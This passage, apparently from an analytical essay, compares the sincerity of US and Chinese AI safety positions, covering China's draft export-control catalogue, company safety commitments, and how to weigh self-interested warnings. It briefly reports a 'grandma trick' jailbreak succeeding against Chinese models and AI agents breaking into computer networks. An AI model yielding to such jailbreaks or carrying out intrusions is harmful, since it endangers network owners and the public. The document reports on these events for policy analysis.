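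Chinese commentators added reasons that have little to do with safety. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said the catalogue would stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese agent developer that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. Rong describes the draft as the start of a phase in which "technology sovereignty" comes first.

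Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, defended the draft in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). It predicted that clear, non-discriminatory rules would bring China more discourse power once international bodies adopted them. Chinese critics accuse the Western institutes of seeking similar influence.

### If Washington had published the same list

Chinese critics would very probably call this draft containment if it had come from the US Commerce Department. Hu Dingkun had already made a similar charge about American limits on access to advanced models. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls" when it commented on additions to the Entity List. A list that put solar cells beside AI malware would have been easy to criticize in the same way.

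Some of the draft's details would strengthen their case. A rule based on being in the world's top ten measures competitive rank, and a model that can help attack a power grid is no safer if it ranks eleventh. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which makes more sense for protecting a lead than for preventing misuse, unless defences improve in the meantime.

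The ministry promises easier terms for some exports between members of WAICO, the organisation that China promoted. If Washington gave its partners such a preference, Chinese officials would call them a small circle. Yuyuan Tantian criticises the American diffusion rule for sorting countries this way, but doesn't mention that the Chinese draft has the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and the same exemption for openly published models.

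The exemption for open models is the weakest part of the safety case. Anyone can download Kimi K3, despite the hacking ability that American and British testers found in it. The draft would stop a Chinese company from selling a specialised malware tool to a foreign buyer, but the buyer could still download a general model with some of the same capabilities. Colville had predicted that Beijing would keep supporting open-source AI, however dangerous the models became, because its industrial strategy depends on it.

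Even so, "containment" would be the wrong word for most of the draft. The American chip controls deny China something it needs and cannot yet make in sufficient quantity. American companies have no comparable need for Chinese model technology, and people in the United States could still use Chinese AI products. The solar controls come closer to containment, because Chinese companies lead that industry and other countries want to build their own solar industries. The phrase "overextension of security" describes the solar controls well.

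Five days after publishing the draft, the ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A government can restrict its own exporters and still object when another government punishes them, so the two positions don't plainly contradict each other. But the ministry can no longer consistently object to AI export controls in principle.

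### What the companies promised and did

Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024. According to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), they promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research. The summary does not mention a level of danger at which a company would have to stop, although the Seoul commitments asked companies to set one.

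In July 2025 eighteen companies described 43 of their safety practices, including how they organise their safety teams and attack their own models to find flaws. By January 2026 the safety commitments had 22 signatories, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, drafted the commitments, so it has an interest in their success. CAICT suggests that future testing could establish whether the disclosures are true, which implies that nobody had yet checked them systematically. Colville's success with the grandma trick counts against DeepSeek and Alibaba, since both had promised rigorous testing.

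Sources disagree on whether the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at Seoul, or joined later, have acted on them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the Shanghai conference of July 2025, found that none had fulfilled the commitments. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, as having published a safety framework and begun to implement it. Zhipu may have acted between the two publications, or they may have used different standards.

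All five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had published frameworks. The institute rated Anthropic and xAI highest for putting theirs into practice, but it relied on the companies' own survey answers. Eight months later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and concluded that inadequate safety was "a global problem, not a regional one". The institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, which gives it reasons to mark companies harshly, but those reasons apply equally to Chinese and American companies.

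American companies have a poor record on their most demanding safety promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. The companies have done better on less demanding promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on what they had disclosed about eight promises made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and scores varied widely. Leading American companies have published more about safety than most Chinese ones, but they have also retreated from stricter promises than the Chinese companies seem to have made.

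### Four tests for both sides

Critics in both countries judge safety advocates by much the same signs. They ask whether an advocate works with the state, wants rules only for rivals, has sacrificed anything for the position, and keeps to it when the political or competitive advantage shifts.

| | Ties to the state | Rules for rivals only? | Cost to the speaker | Same position after advantage shifts? |
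|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Defence and intelligence work | Chip limits for China; testing and pacing for all | Lost Chinese revenue; a six-week delay | Yes on chips; weakened its promise to pause |
| CAISI | Part of the US Commerce Department | Tests American and Chinese models, but calls some foreign ones "adversary" AI | Little | No: name and task changed under Trump |
| Western scientists such as Bengio and Russell | Some advisory work | No | Little | Yes, since 2023 |
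| Chinese government | It is the state | No: content rules cover services in China, and the draft covers Chinese exporters | Burdens its companies, but spares open models | Doubtful: expanded its own controls as China caught up |
| Chinese companies | Must file models with the regulator | No | Little so far | Too early to tell |
| Yao, Zeng and colleagues | Official backing for CnAISDA; advisory posts | No | Their proposals would burden Chinese open models | Yes, since 2023 |

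Both sides have ties to the state, so such ties do little to distinguish them. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the National Security Agency has reportedly used Mythos. AI Frontiers notes that an official from China's powerful state planning commission has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA. Disqualifying everyone with such connections would leave few people who know much about frontier models.

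A better test is whether rules apply only to rivals, but governments can pass it too easily. China's draft looks even-handed because it binds Chinese exporters, but it controls only exports, so Chinese agencies could still develop the malware technology that foreigners may not buy. Xie Hui's complaint about judging a technology by its owner therefore applies to the Chinese draft too, at least on malware.

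The last test is the most revealing because it shows who adopts a principle only while it helps them. Yuyuan Tantian is open about why China's policy changed. It says China was mostly on the defensive when foreigners were withholding technology, but has to manage what it owns now that it leads in more fields. China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001, but applying such controls to frontier AI is new. American companies likewise found reasons to soften their pause commitments as competition grew.

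A changed position can also be honest. Amodei, for example, came to support a slowdown after models had become far more dangerous. Critics should ask whether the speaker's reason would still have applied if changing position had been inconvenient.

Scientists on both sides have been the most consistent. Yao and Zeng gave much the same warnings when China was far behind in AI as when it was a few months behind. This is good evidence that they believe what they say, but weak evidence of what Beijing will do. Colville doubts that Chinese scientists, however sincere, can push against government priorities.

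### When a suspect speaker is right

These tests don't show whether AI is dangerous. Anthropic profits if Washington restricts its Chinese competitors, but AI models can break into computer networks, as OpenAI's agents did in July. China's commerce ministry wants to keep valuable technology at home, but AI that writes malware could damage a hospital or a power grid. CnAISDA's official backing doesn't make its warning about catastrophic risks false.

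A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should count as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks a new model is as likely to be dangerous as not. If its developer would warn of danger 90 percent of the time when the model was dangerous and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise the listener's estimate to 60 percent, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. A warning from an independent tester who caught real dangers just as often but raised false alarms only 10 percent of the time should raise it to 90 percent. If a company would give the same warning whatever the facts, its warning should leave the estimate at 50 percent. Critics are therefore wrong to treat a self-serving warning as proof that the danger is invented.

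Claims from a doubtful source are best checked independently. Yuyuan Tantian points out that training a top model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, and anyone can examine a model whose weights are public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore repeat many of CAISI's tests on Kimi K3 if CAISI published enough of its method. Closed American models are harder to check because outsiders depend on whatever access the company allows. Chinese readers therefore have more reason to be sceptical of Anthropic's statements about Mythos than of American findings about a model they can download.

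Motives matter more when someone makes a promise or proposes a remedy. Each side has to judge the other's aims and past conduct, because no laboratory test can establish whether Washington would relax its chip controls after a safety agreement or whether Beijing would report an embarrassing accident. A Chinese official could, without contradiction, believe Amodei about the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and reject his plan for dealing with it. An American official could likewise accept the Chinese ministry's warning about malware and still suspect that the export controls are meant to protect Chinese industry.
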